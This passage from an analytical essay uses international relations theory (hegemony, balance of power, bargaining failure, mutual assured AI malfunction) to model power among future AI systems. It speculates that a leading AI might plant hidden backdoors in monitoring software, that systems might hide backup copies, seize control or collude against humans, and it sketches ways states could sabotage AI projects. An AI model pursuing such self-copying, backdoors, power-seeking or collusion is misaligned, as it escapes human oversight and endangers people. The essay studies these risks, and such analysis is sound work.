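The political scientist Robert Keohane accepted that hegemons often build international institutions but denied that the institutions must fall with them. *The demand for international regimes* (Keohane, 1982) explains the growth and decline of shared rules by what states stand to gain from them. He later argued that states can keep cooperating after the hegemon has declined if they expect to deal with each other for a long time.

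In the example, suppose keeping order takes 30 units of resources while someone has to set up monitoring and procedures, but only 20 once they exist. A system that receives a quarter of the benefits could not have built the order alone, but it can maintain it.

*Choosing How to Cooperate* (Stone, Slantchev and London, 2008) treats institutions as investments that help members spot violations sooner, settle disputes faster and organise sanctions more easily. Suppose a cheating system gains 10 units a month until the others notice, then loses 60 because they stop cooperating with it. It ends up 60 ahead if they take a year to notice, but 30 behind if they take three months. An institution can help in this way without enforcement power. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the trade regime that preceded the World Trade Organization, had none, and it helped countries cooperate by making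 clear what they expected of each other.

Gilpin is more suspicious of institutions, because dominant powers design them to serve their own interests. A leading AI system that writes the software for monitoring all the others might likewise leave itself a hidden way in, and its weaker partners may not be skilled enough to find it.

The historical evidence for hegemonic stability theory is thin. The theory grew out of two favourable cases, Britain in the nineteenth century and the United States after 1945, and a contrast with the years between the world wars. Stone and colleagues report mixed results from tests on trade and call the theory "rather thoroughly discredited", although some quantitative work on war supports it. *The War/Hegemony Debate 2* cites the political scientist Timothy McKeown's suggestion that trade opens up during general prosperity and closes in depressions, whoever leads.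 Eichengreen found that monetary cooperation relied heavily on negotiation even when one country was dominant. But Gowa (1989) argues in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups* that the critics overstate their case, because states find it hard to cooperate when each knows things that the others don't.

A weaker claim seems to hold. A dominant member makes order easier to establish, but order can also arise without one. In Stone and colleagues' model, a very large leader gathers a few partners that contribute a lot, while a smaller leader gathers many that contribute little.

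### Does a wide lead keep the peace?

Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued that the United States' lead after the Cold War was durable and good for peace. No other state could hope to win a war or a long rivalry against the United States, so none would try. It could also settle quarrels among other states, because everyone knew that the side it backed would win. Weaker states therefore did better by siding with it than by opposing it. Wohlforth thought the main threat to this peace was that the United States might withdraw from the world.

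Monteiro, in *Unrest Assured*, agrees that war between great powers is impossible when there is only one. But the single great power can still fight weaker states, and if it withdraws, they can fight each other. A small state threatened by the single great power cannot turn to another for protection, as it could if there were two or more. If it doubts the great power's intentions, it may build up its own weapons, and the great power may attack to stop it.

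Between 1990 and 2011 the United States fought in four wars between states and was at war in 13 of those 22 years. Monteiro compares this with earlier periods by counting "great power years", one for each great power in each year. Great powers were at war in 18 per cent of these from 1816 to 1945, when there were several great powers, 16 per cent during the Cold War, and 59 per cent afterwards.

Wohlforth (2012) concedes that the earlier argument left out wars against minor powers and depended on the United States choosing to stay engaged. But he rejects the comparison as "a very convoluted way to say 'Iraq and Afghanistan.'" He holds that the period was the most peaceful on record by other measures, such as the number of wars or a person's chance of dying in one.

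Monteiro's percentages depend on the method of counting, because when there is only one great power, its behaviour alone determines the figure. Monteiro's data show 33 wars involving great powers in the 130 years to 1945 (about 0.25 per year), 3 in the 44 years of the Cold War (about 0.07), and 4 in the 22 years after it (about 0.18). By this count, such wars were less frequent with one great power than with several, but more frequent than with two. A single case of 22 years is too little evidence to settle much.

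Monteiro's mechanism could still apply to AI. A weak system facing one dominant system would have no rival power to protect it, and ordinary precautions, such as hiding backup copies, could look to the leader like preparations for an attack. Wohlforth's argument also relied on the leader staying ahead for decades. If an AI leader's advantage might last only a year, the other systems have a reason to wait quietly until they can challenge it.

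### What a leading AI system might supply

No AI system has yet acted as a hegemon, so we can only infer how one would behave. It might find and repair flaws in software that all the systems depend on. Such repairs are close to a pure public good, since fixing a shared network protects everyone on it. A leader that relied heavily on the network might well make them without compensation.

Settling disputes is different, because the leader can refuse to hear a case. If two systems both claim the same block of computing time, it can demand payment for a ruling, or rule for whichever one supports it. Detecting rule-breakers falls between the two, because the leader could publish what it finds or sell warnings to its allies. The leader can more easily control other systems through a service when it can easily exclude them from it.

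One reason the leader might leave the weaker systems anything is that fighting destroys resources. In the earlier bargaining example, the system that would win nine fights in ten could expect 72 per cent of the resources from fighting, so it does better to settle if the other side will accept 28 per cent or less. If it would win 99 fights in 100, and fighting destroyed only 2 per cent of the resources, the other side could get at most about 3 per cent by settling.

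A leader may also need what the others produce, or care about its reputation. Gowa argued that a hegemon that considers the future may refrain from exploiting weaker states because it wants them to keep dealing with it. Both reasons are probably weaker for AI than for states, because an AI leader could run copies of itself on its partners' hardware. If the copies worked as well as the partners had, the leader would lose nothing by replacing its partners.

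### When hegemony becomes sole rule

Monteiro argues that a world with one great power is still anarchic, because the strongest state cannot control what happens everywhere, and other states can follow their own policies on matters they care about more than it does. The system becomes a hierarchy once the strongest state can control how all the others behave towards each other. Monteiro calls only a state with that much control a hegemon, whereas most of the writers above use the word for any leader that makes and enforces the rules.

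Whether a leading AI system shares power or rules alone depends on how much it would lose by taking back the others' share. Monteiro separates "major powers", which have a plausible chance of avoiding defeat if the strongest state attacks, from "minor powers", which do not. A system with its own data centre, power supply and good defences might be a major power. A system that rents its chips from the leader has only what the leader allows it, however generous the terms. The same leader could therefore share power with the first system and rule the second. If it could take everything from both without loss, perhaps after gaining a decisive advantage, it would be the sole ruler even if it never did so.

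A leader can cross this line by keeping order. It needs access to the other systems' servers to check them for forbidden copies, and the same access might let it shut them down. The weaker systems would then gain protection from each other but lose their protection from the leader.

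## The view that several rivals keep each other in check

Hegemonic stability theorists rely on a strong leader to keep order, but balance-of-power theorists see that leader as the main danger and expect weaker powers to resist it. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), Waltz argued that an upset balance will one day return and that a world with a single great power is the least durable kind. If AI systems behave the same way, unequal ones could share power for a long time without a ruler or goodwill, provided none gets too far ahead.

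### Balancing, bandwagoning and leaving the work to others

A system that faces a stronger rival can balance, by building up its own strength or by allying with others against the rival. It can also bandwagon, which means siding with the rival to try to get protection or a share of the gains. Or it can pass the buck, which means leaving the balancing to others.

Balance-of-power theorists expect balancing to be common because joining the strongest side is dangerous once it wins. A small AI system that helps the strongest one to destroy another has no potential allies left against it. The small system is safer with a partner closer to its own size, so a system that can choose should join the weaker of two coalitions.

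*The Foundations of Political Realism* (Poulshock, 2019) compares ways of responding to a rival, using a mathematical model in which agents spend power to help or harm each other. In one example, an agent with a few followers faced a powerful rival and did best by forming an alliance. Attacking the rival left the agent worse off than doing nothing. The rival would probably have refused an offer to cooperate, because it would have lost by accepting. Another agent would probably have wanted compensation for fighting the rival instead, because it would have done badly in the fight.

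But agents are tempted to leave balancing to others who might do it anyway. In another of Poulshock's examples, several weak agents can rebel against a dominant one. Those that stay out do better than if nobody had rebelled, because the fighting weakens the dominant agent without harming them. Only the second-strongest agent prefers a rebellion by everyone to no rebellion. Balancing therefore has the same free-rider problem as keeping order. Among AI systems, the second-strongest would be the most likely to organise resistance, so the strongest would have a reason to watch it closely or offer it benefits for not rebelling.

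### A model with three systems

Ordeshook, Niou and Rose (1989), in *The Balance of Power*, used game theory to work out when a group of states with no authority above them is stable. In a simple version of their model, each state has an amount of a resource that also determines its strength in war. Any coalition with more than half of the total can defeat the rest and take what they have.

Suppose AI systems A, B and C hold 100 units of power between them. If A has 55, B has 25 and C has 20, A can defeat B and C even if they ally, because together they have only 45. The weaker systems therefore have to ally against the leader before it has half of the total.

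If systems A, B and C divide power 40/35/25, any two of them can defeat the third. If A and B threaten C, C can save itself by giving 10 units to A, which makes the division 50/35/15. A has no reason to refuse, because 50 is also the most it could get by joining B in a fight against C. B would never agree to a split of the spoils that left A with more than half, because A could then turn on B.

The new division is then stable. B and C together are exactly as strong as A, so neither side can defeat the other. A could still defeat C with B's help, or B with C's, but if A gained even one unit by doing so, it would have more than half the total and could defeat its partner too. B and C will therefore each refuse to help A if A would gain from the fight, and A has no reason to fight if it wouldn't.

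C could have appeased B instead, but that would have taken 15 units. The result also depends on who threatens whom. If A and C had threatened B, B would have given A the 10 units, and the division would have frozen at 50/25/25.

Ordeshook and colleagues distinguish system stability, in which no state faces the loss of its sovereignty, from resource stability, in which shares change only because economies grow at different rates. Three states with 40, 35 and 25 percent of the resources have system stability but not resource stability, because all can survive but one may have to give up resources. With a 50/35/15 split, they have both. In *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*, Wagner found that groups of two to five actors can be stable even if one actor's gain is always another's loss. Conflicting interests made the groups more stable, and three was, in one precise sense, the most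 stable number.

Uneven growth seriously threatens this kind of stability. Suppose A's capability grows by 10 per cent a month and that of B and C by 5 per cent. Starting from 50/35/15, A has 51 per cent of the total after one month and can defeat the other two together, so C's transfer has protected it for only a few weeks. Starting from 40/35/25, A would need about nine months to reach half. The 50/35/15 division therefore looks the most secure when capabilities are fixed but is the least secure once the leader grows faster, and C should consider growth rates before making the transfer.

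### When the two leaders are almost equal

Power transition theorists think rough equality is dangerous, and Kim (1992), in *Power Transitions and Great Power War from Westphalia to Waterloo*, found support for this even when the challenger caught up with the help of allies. In Poulshock's model, by contrast, if the two leading powers are roughly equal, neither gains by fighting and both gain by cooperating. But if they differ slightly in size, the larger one can gain by starting a fight.

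A calculation with Poulshock's settings suggests why a slight difference in power matters. Suppose two AI systems have 10 and 9 units of power, and each spends a tenth of its units per round attacking the other. Each unit spent destroys three of the rival's. After one round they have 6.3 and 5.1 units. After four rounds they have 2.3 and 0.2, and the next round wipes out the smaller one. The stronger side does more damage than it suffers in every round, so its lead keeps growing. If both had started with 10, they would have shrunk together and neither would have won.

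The winner is left with less than a quarter of its original strength. A third system that had 5 units and stayed out of the fight would now be more than twice as strong as the winner. A leader that foresaw this would have a good reason not to attack, which is one way a third party helps keep the peace. Poulshock's finding mostly leaves out such reactions, because the agents judge each option as if everyone would carry on as before. Poulshock also chose the settings because they seemed to produce the expected behaviour, so the finding illustrates how tension could arise but is little evidence of how often it does.

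Two leading AI systems would rarely stay exactly equal, since each upgrade would put one slightly ahead. If Poulshock is right, two close rivals would be under some tension nearly all the time and would depend on third parties to prevent conflict.

### Whether people are safer with many systems

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think that a balance among AI systems, if it lasts, would probably be good for people. In a thought experiment, they suppose that each powerful AI system has a one in ten chance of being aligned, meaning that its values match humanity's. If a single system defeats all the others, people have a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome. If a large population of systems survives, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein would rather have this minority of advocates than depend on a single system being aligned.

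This depends on how many advocates people need. The table gives the chances if each system's alignment is independent of the others'.

| Surviving systems | Chance that at least 5 per cent are aligned | Chance that at least 30 per cent are aligned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 10 | 65 per cent | 7 per cent |
| 100 | 98 per cent | Practically zero |

Having many systems makes the aligned share predictable, which helps only if that share is large enough. If each system has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned and people need three aligned systems in every ten, they are better off relying on a single system. The chances are also unlikely to be independent. If all developers use similar data and training methods, the same flaw could appear in every system. In the extreme case where the systems are either all aligned or all misaligned, the chance that they are aligned is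 10 per cent however many there are.

An advocate's position may matter more than the number of advocates. Suppose two hostile blocs have 46 and 44 units of capability, and an aligned system has the other 10. Either bloc needs the aligned system for a majority, so the aligned system could demand protection for people in return for its support. If the blocs had 60 and 30, the larger would have a majority alone, and the smaller couldn't reach one even with the aligned system's help. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that small states can have influence in coalitions, and the best reading of this is probably that they have it when they can tip the balance.

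*Multipolar AI Is Underrated*, a post about projects that the Foresight Institute would like to fund, gives other reasons to prefer several systems. It warns that a single organisation in charge could fix its values permanently, that competition for control of it would favour ruthless people, and that it would test its AI less thoroughly than many independent groups would. With several systems, people might also get more than one attempt at alignment. If the first powerful system turned out badly but had not already taken over, others could contain it while developers learned from the mistake.

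War is the main drawback, as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge. In the table's most favourable case with ten systems, people have a 65 per cent chance if there is no war. If a war that killed everyone broke out half of the time, they would still have about a 32 per cent chance, which is three times their chance with a single system. But if people needed 30 per cent of the systems to be aligned, ten systems would be worse than one even without war.

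Several systems could coexist for a long time because a leader has to turn its advantage into control before its rivals catch up, and many ways of doing so are slow. Winning political power can take years, and so can earning enough money to buy up the world's computing power. A cyberattack would be much faster, so coexistence depends heavily on how well the rivals can defend themselves. It also depends on whether AI that improves AI widens the gap.

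### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a balance that depends on sabotage. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to use AI to dominate the others, its rivals disable the project, and since every state expects this, none tries. Rivals would also disable a project that seemed likely to escape its makers' control. This balance is among the states competing to build AI systems, not among the systems themselves.

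Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think rival states already keep each other in check by default, because attacking an AI project is much easier than protecting one. A state can start by spying on the developers. It can then bribe an insider or use hackers to quietly spoil a training run, and because training results are hard to predict, the victim may not be sure that anyone interfered. If that fails, it can openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Building the data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long and could raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars. The site would still be vulnerable to insiders and hackers, and rivals could attack it before it was finished.

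Sabotage could protect weak parties even after ordinary balancing has failed. With a 55/25/20 split, B and C cannot defeat A in a war, but either might be able to ruin its next training run. Suppose A keeps its 55 units if it does nothing, gets all 100 if it makes a successful bid for dominance, and falls to 40 if a rival sabotages the bid. The bid is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above one in four. If B and C each have an even chance of stopping it, and they act independently, A's chance is exactly one in four, so A would do better to hold back if either rival were even slightly better at sabotage.

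For this to work, the saboteurs have to notice the bid in time and distinguish it from ordinary AI work. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore want inspections, possibly by AI inspectors that protect a site's secrets by reporting only whether it is following the rules. They want states to make clear which acts would provoke which responses, and to build data centres far from cities. They also suggest that states agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences so that each remained vulnerable to the other.

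It is harder to ensure that states sabotage only bids for dominance. A leader could just as easily sabotage a rival that was merely catching up, and deterrence would then protect the leader's position instead of the balance. Carrying out the threat is also dangerous. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* points out that powers with civilisation-destroying weapons may strike first if they believe that one project is about to take over.

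The plan also depends on the targets being large and fixed, which an AI system with hidden copies would not be. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope the standoff will give states time and a reason to accept inspections, since a state that can show its project is harmless is less likely to be attacked. They don't intend the standoff to last for decades.

### Balancing that comes too late

Waltz concedes that the theory can't predict when a balance will return. States are under pressure to balance, but how soon they respond depends on their governments. This is a fair answer to critics who point to the United States' long lead after the Cold War, although it makes the theory hard to refute. The prospect of an eventual balance is less reassuring for AI systems. A state that has lost its independence still has its people, who may win it back a generation later, but an AI system can't recover once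 a rival has deleted every copy of it.

In the example where A grows by 10 per cent a month and its rivals by 5 per cent, B and C have about nine months to combine before A has half of the total. If they take a year to notice the danger and agree on what to do, they may never restore the balance. AI systems could perhaps move faster than governments, since they might negotiate in hours and copy themselves onto new hardware. But the leader could use the same speed, so the outcome depends on how fast the others respond compared with how fast the leader grows.

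Waltz also argues that dominant powers tend to weaken themselves over time by taking on too many tasks abroad. A dominant AI system that could copy itself for every new task might avoid this, at least until it ran short of hardware.

A leader can also prevent balancing. In 1991 France and Germany hoped to develop a separate European defence, but the American government warned its allies against taking independent positions. The plan ended up inside NATO, the American-led alliance. Many Europeans accepted this because they preferred a distant leader to one next door. Similarly, if two weaker AI systems compete for the same chips, each might accept a strong leader that has no interest in those chips to avoid being dominated by the other.

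### Coalitions that break up or turn on the weak

Even if a coalition forms in time, the leader may be able to split it. In one of Poulshock's examples, a strong agent faces two weaker agents allied against it. It attacks one and offers to cooperate with the other, which does better by betraying its ally than by standing with it. In the three-system model, though, a weak system should be harder to win over. If A, B and C hold 40, 35 and 25 units and A asks C to help destroy B, C will be safe afterwards only if it gets at least 25 of B's units, enough to match A at 50 each. C should refuse anything less, although a system that looks only one step ahead might accept.

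Coalitions often dissolve once the danger has passed. Waltz sees no great problem in this, because an alliance only has to last as long as the threat does. The two great alliances in Europe before the First World War had hardly any institutions but lasted because the main members of each saw a pressing threat from outside. The same reasoning suggests that AI systems could resist a common rival without trusting each other very much, as long as they agree on who the rival is. A leading system could prevent that agreement by hiding its strength.

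Collusion among the strong is a more serious objection. Suppose four systems have 40, 35, 20 and 5 units of power. Any two of the larger three have a majority, so nobody needs the smallest as an ally. The smallest can't protect itself by giving up its units either, because the largest system would need 10 more to reach half. The larger three can divide its 5 units in proportion to their own strength without changing the balance among themselves. Russia, Prussia and Austria divided Poland in the eighteenth century without destroying the balance among themselves. People could be in Poland's position if AI systems held most of the power and none of them needed human support.

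People would have some protection if they were useful to AI systems. In Poulshock's model, a strong agent may defend a much weaker one that gives it tribute, because an attack on the weaker agent threatens a source of the strong agent's power. This motive fades when the two are closer in size, since the strong agent may then prefer to see a potential rival weakened. It would also fade if AI systems could do everything that people do for them. People would then have to rely on aligned systems strong enough to deter attackers.

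### Whether competition wears away good values

A balance of power preserves competition, which may slowly reduce the relative power of the systems that treat people best. Suppose two AI systems start out equal. One reinvests all its earnings and grows by 20 per cent a year. The other spends a tenth of its earnings on people and grows by 18 per cent. After about 41 years, the second system is half the size of the first. If those were monthly growth rates, it would take less than three and a half years. In Mohseni's model, restrained variants also lose ground to grasping ones unless someone punishes the grasping ones.

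The generous system could instead grow as fast as its rival now and help people later. But people might need help in the meantime, and they would struggle to tell whether the system was postponing its generosity or had given it up. A better reply is that while people still control chips, electricity and permission to operate, they can favour the systems that treat them well. In the example, an advantage worth two percentage points of growth would cancel the generous system's loss.

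In human societies, law-abiding members cooperate to stop criminals from taking over. Something similar could work among AI systems if well-behaved ones held most of the capability and defence were not much harder than attack. This would limit open aggression, but the systems' values could still change gradually as they learned from each other and designed their successors. Most random changes would probably move those values further from what people want. Developers could try to prevent this by copying a system's goals exactly into each successor, but they would also copy any mistakes in those goals.

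## The view that rapid shifts, not inequality, break agreements

Bargaining theorists argue that rivals can coexist at any level of inequality if each one's share matches its strength, and that agreements fail when strength changes too fast. Theorists of power transition, hegemony and the balance of power instead think stability depends on how capability is distributed, though they disagree about which distribution is safest. If bargaining theorists are right, a weak AI system may be safe beside a strong one as long as both grow at the same rate, and two equal systems are in danger if one is about to pull ahead.

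### Why fighting needs explaining

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why states fight when fighting wastes resources. Suppose two states dispute $100. Each can pay $20 to go to war, with an even chance of winning the whole sum, so each can expect $30 from war (half of $100, less $20). Any split that gives both of them more than $30 is better for both. To explain a war, one therefore has to explain why the two sides didn't agree on such a split. It isn't enough to say that one side expected to gain from the war, or that no world government prevented it.

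Two AI systems might fight because they can't divide the prize, such as control of a power grid that only one of them can run. But Fearon points out that Mafia families have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts that they might otherwise have fought over. Powell generalises the point in *War as a Commitment Problem*. War is a kind of destructive lottery, so both sides would do better with a peaceful lottery that gave them the same odds. However, the loser may refuse to accept the result and attack anyway. Powell therefore counts indivisible prizes as a commitment problem, because both sides prefer the bargain to fighting but one of them will later have reason to break it.

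### A bargain for any level of inequality

Powell uses the bargaining model introduced earlier, in which a side with a chance *p* of winning can expect *p*(1 − *d*) from a fight that destroys a fraction *d* of the shared resources. If AI system A currently holds a share *q*, it prefers to fight its rival B when *p*(1 − *d*) is greater than *q*.

Suppose A would win six fights in ten against B, and fighting would destroy a fifth of the resources. A can expect 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 of the resources from fighting, and B can expect 0.32. If A holds only 0.4, it would rather fight. B can prevent this by giving A another 0.08, which leaves B with 0.52, much more than it could expect from a fight. Any share for A from 0.48 to 0.68 suits both systems, because it leaves B with at least 0.32. The width of this range, 0.2, is the bargaining surplus, the amount the two save by not fighting.

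If A were stronger, the range would move but stay just as wide. With a 50% chance of winning, A's share could be from 0.40 to 0.60, and with a 90% chance, from 0.72 to 0.92. So peace is possible at any level of inequality if shares follow capability and fighting still causes some loss.

### When shares lag behind strength

The model assumes that A and B can change their shares whenever they need to, but votes, vetoes and fixed quotas of computing power are harder to change. *A Theory of Power Wars* (Herrera, Morelli and Nunnari, 2020) studies this problem by separating military power, a side's chance of winning a war, from political power, which determines its share in peacetime. In the paper's simplest model, the cost of war is random and equally likely to take any value from zero to the total resources. The probability of war then equals the gap between the two kinds of power.

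If an AI system would win 60 per cent of fights but the rules give it 40 per cent of the resources, the probability of war is 20 per cent. If it would win 90 per cent of fights and gets 90 per cent of the resources, the probability is zero. In the 60–40 case, the probability rises from 20 to 38 per cent if the systems think ahead and the winner of a war would keep everything for a second period too.

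Herrera and colleagues also studied 325 pairs of neighbouring countries between 1960 and 2011. They used each country's share of the pair's troops to stand for military power and its share of the pair's economic output to stand for political power. The odds of a conflict starting were about 8 to 12 times as high with a complete mismatch between the two shares as with none, depending on the other factors they controlled for. With a mismatch of 20 percentage points, the odds were roughly one and a half times as high as with none.

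This is a correlation, and causation may partly run the other way, since a country that expects a war will recruit more troops. Economic output is also a crude measure of political power. Still, the mismatch is easier to observe than dissatisfaction, which power transition theorists have struggled to measure. Anyone who can estimate what an AI system could take by force can compare that with what the system has.

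### When strength shifts

Agreements can also break down when the parties are free to adjust their shares. Suppose A and B divide resources worth 1 every month, and fighting would permanently destroy a fifth of them. A would have a 0.6 chance of winning a fight today, but B is about to finish an upgrade that will raise its own chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.7. After the upgrade, B can expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 a month from fighting, so A will be able to keep at most 0.44. If A fights today, it can expect 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 a month from now on.

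Both would gain if B promised to leave A half of the resources forever. But A knows that B will have no reason to keep this promise once it is stronger, so A attacks while it is still ahead. Neither system has made a mistake. Fearon stresses that the declining side may not expect its rival to attack later, but fears the peace it will have to accept.

Fearon's example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Even if a stronger Russia never attacked, it could have pushed harder in the Balkans and endangered Germany's ally Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders more willing to risk a war but was not enough to cause one by itself.

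More generally, let Δ be the increase in the rising side's chance of winning. By waiting, the declining side gives up Δ(1 − *d*) of its expected payoff from fighting, and the most it can gain is the whole bargaining surplus, *d*. Rivals that care about the future almost as much as the present will therefore fight if Δ(1 − *d*) is greater than *d*. When fighting destroys a fifth of the resources, they will fight if the shift is more than 0.25. B's upgrade raises its chance of winning by 0.3, so it leads to war. After a shift of 0.2, A could still keep up to 0.52, so it would do better to wait.

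The condition does not depend on the starting odds, *p*. Powell derives a general rule that covers this case and several others: bargaining fails if the amount one side can secure by force grows from one period to the next by more than the bargaining surplus.

Speed matters because a rising system can compensate its rival only while it is still weak. Suppose A and B expect to share resources for ten years, and B is rising. Fighting today would give A 0.48 of each month's resources, or 57.6 months' worth in total. If B's rise takes a month, the most B can credibly offer is everything for that month and 0.44 for each of the remaining 119, a total of 53.4, so A attacks. If the rise takes a year, B can offer everything for 12 months and 0.44 for each of the other 108, a total of 59.5. Peace becomes possible if the rise takes about nine months or more. A shift that meets Powell's rule guarantees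 a war, but in this example a shift spread over a few months can also cause one.

Giving up everything for a year is an extreme form of compensation, and an AI system that gave up all its computing power would probably stop growing, which would also remove the danger. Fearon notes that a rising state may want to give away some of its new strength to avoid an attack.

How much a rising side can offer also depends on how much there is to divide. Powell's *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* gives the example of a government of the poor that wants to stop the rich from mounting a coup during a slump. The government can cut taxes on the rich now, but they know that once the economy recovers, a coup will be harder and their taxes will go up again, so they may act during the slump. Loans or foreign aid could help by giving the government more to offer immediately. Among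 AI systems, a shortage of chips or electricity could be dangerous because it would leave a rising system with less to offer.

Powell doubts that shifts larger than the bargaining surplus are common, because a side that is falling behind can usually put more of its resources into arms. This objection is serious for states but probably weaker for AI systems, since a new training method might make one system much more capable in weeks, while its rival would need months or years to build another data centre.

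### The advantage of striking first

Fearon compares two rivals under anarchy to a pair of gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot. People often keep promises because they expect to meet again and could be punished for breaking them. That threat doesn't work here, because a dead gunslinger can't punish his killer, and an AI system that lost every copy of itself in a surprise attack couldn't punish its attacker.

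In Powell's model, suppose attacking first raises a side's chance of winning by *f*, and being attacked lowers it by the same amount. With *f* = 0.1, A would win seven fights in ten if it struck first, so it needs a share of at least 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 to stay peaceful. B would win half of the fights if it struck first, so it needs 0.40. Both stay peaceful only if A's share is between 0.56 and 0.60. With *f* = 0.15, A needs 0.60 and B needs 0.44, which add up to more than there is to divide.

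No peaceful division exists if 2*f*(1 − *d*) is greater than *d*. This condition has the same form as the one for a shift over time, with 2*f* in place of Δ. Powell explains that a side that keeps talking gives its rival the chance to strike first, and so shifts the odds against itself.

Fearon thinks first-strike advantages are rarely large enough to cause a war on their own. The European powers had lived in peace with much the same weapons for some time before July 1914. More often, such an advantage narrows the range of acceptable bargains, which makes some other problem more likely to prevent agreement.

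### Hidden strength

Hidden information about strength is the second main cause of war in Fearon's account. Suppose fighting destroys a fifth of the resources, and A and B each think they have a two-thirds chance of winning. Each will then demand at least 0.53 of the resources, and no division can satisfy both. In general, bargaining fails if the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 1/(1 − *d*), where *d* is the share that fighting destroys. In this example, that limit is 1.25.

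Two sides that disagree about their relative strength can't easily settle the matter by sharing information. Each can get a better deal by exaggerating its strength, so the other has no reason to believe its claims. A side may also need to hide its real advantages to keep them. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and had planned its attack accordingly. Telling the Russians about the plan might have persuaded them to compromise, but it would also have helped them defeat the attack. An AI system that had found a flaw in its rival's software would be in the same position, because the rival could repair the flaw as soon as it saw the evidence.

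Hidden information is a poor explanation for long wars. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, and by then each side should have had a good idea of the other's strength. Powell also points out that Britain became more certain of Hitler's aims during 1939 and that this made war more likely, whereas in most models based on hidden information, learning the truth leads to a settlement. Fearon knew of no clear case in the diplomatic record in which leaders lowered their estimate of their own chances of winning because an opponent refused to back down, although they often changed their minds about how willing the opponent was to fight.

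Both causes are also limited in what they can predict. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and that chance partly determines whether a particular war breaks out.

### How costly fighting has to be

A shift in power, a first-strike advantage and overconfidence all prevent a bargain at the same threshold, *d*/(1 − *d*), which the table gives in percentage points of the chance of winning. The size of a first-strike advantage is the difference between a side's chance of winning when it attacks and its chance when its rival does. The size of overconfidence is the amount by which the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 100 per cent.

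| Share of resources that fighting destroys | Threshold for war |
|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 1 point |
| 5 per cent | 5 points |
| 10 per cent | 11 points |
| 20 per cent | 25 points |
| 33 per cent | 50 points |

Smaller problems can combine to prevent a bargain. If fighting destroys a fifth of the resources, a first-strike advantage of 15 points or overconfidence of 15 points alone still leaves room for a bargain, but the two together do not.

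Wars between states destroy cities and kill soldiers, but an AI system that broke into a rival's data centre might capture the machines undamaged. If such an attack destroyed only 5 per cent of the resources, the table suggests that a shift of about 5 points could be enough to cause it, and a routine upgrade might produce a shift that large.

However, making conflict more damaging does not always make it less likely. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) models two players who can each seize some disputed territory, leaving the other to choose between giving way and fighting. If conflict would be very damaging, each player expects the other to give way and is more tempted to seize the territory. If both try at once, they fight. Baliga and Sjöström suggest that this may explain the many provocations and proxy wars of the Cold War.

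Staying at peace can also be expensive. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely would push the United States into war or some form of dictatorship. When Powell adds the cost of defence to the model, at least one of two patient rivals prefers war if their combined defence spending is greater than what fighting would destroy. Suppose A and B each spend 12 per cent of their combined resources every month on guarding against the other. Together they spend 24 per cent a month, while a war would destroy 20 per cent and leave the winner with nobody to guard against. The arrangement fails even though neither side is growing, so preventing shifts in power is not always enough to keep the peace.

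### Slow and fast overtaking

Power transition theory and the theory of commitment problems disagree most clearly about a slow overtaking. In the earlier example, the challenger spent either 6 or 43 months in the parity band. If each month in the band is equally risky, the slow crossing is much more dangerous, but bargaining theorists would expect the fast crossing to be more dangerous.

Suppose each system's chance of winning equals its share of their combined capability. Crossing the whole band then raises the challenger's chance by only about ten percentage points, which is too little to cause a war if fighting destroys a fifth of the resources. But the challenger keeps growing after it leaves the band. At the faster rate, it gains 25 points over its starting position in about 16 months. At the slower rate, the same gain takes about nine years, which gives the two systems much longer to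 adjust how they divide the resources.

The two theories also disagree about cases where the two sides never come near parity. Suppose a leader has a 90 per cent chance of winning a fight, and its rival is about to make a breakthrough that will raise the rival's chance from 10 to 40 per cent. The rival would then have two-thirds of the leader's capability, still well below the band. But the leader can expect 0.72 of the resources if it fights now, and could keep at most 0.68 after the breakthrough.

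| Situation | Power transition theory | Theory of commitment problems |
|---|---|---|
| A dissatisfied challenger overtakes slowly | Dangerous for years | Usually peaceful if shares can change |
| A dissatisfied challenger overtakes quickly | Dangerous near parity | Most dangerous before the shift |
| A weak system rises fast but stays far behind | Safe | Dangerous if the shift is large enough |
| Two equal systems grow at the same rate | Dangerous if one is dissatisfied | Peaceful if their shares are about equal |

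They also differ on who attacks. Organski and Kugler expected the challenger to start the war, whereas in Powell's model of shifting power the declining leader starts it. Either could happen, depending on how easily the parties can change their shares. If a rising system's share is stuck at its old level, it has a reason to attack, as Herrera and colleagues found. If its share will grow as soon as its strength does, the leader has a reason to attack first. An agreement among AI systems therefore has to let shares change, but gradually enough that the leader would rather accept the change than fight.

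Baliga and Sjöström offer an intermediate view, using a model in which each side is unsure how averse the other is to a challenge. When a much weaker challenger gains a little strength, it becomes bolder, which raises the risk of conflict. Once the challenger is strong enough, the leader becomes more cautious, which lowers the risk. The danger in their model depends on the challenger's relative strength, as in power transition theory, but it need not peak at parity.

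### From people and AI to several AI systems

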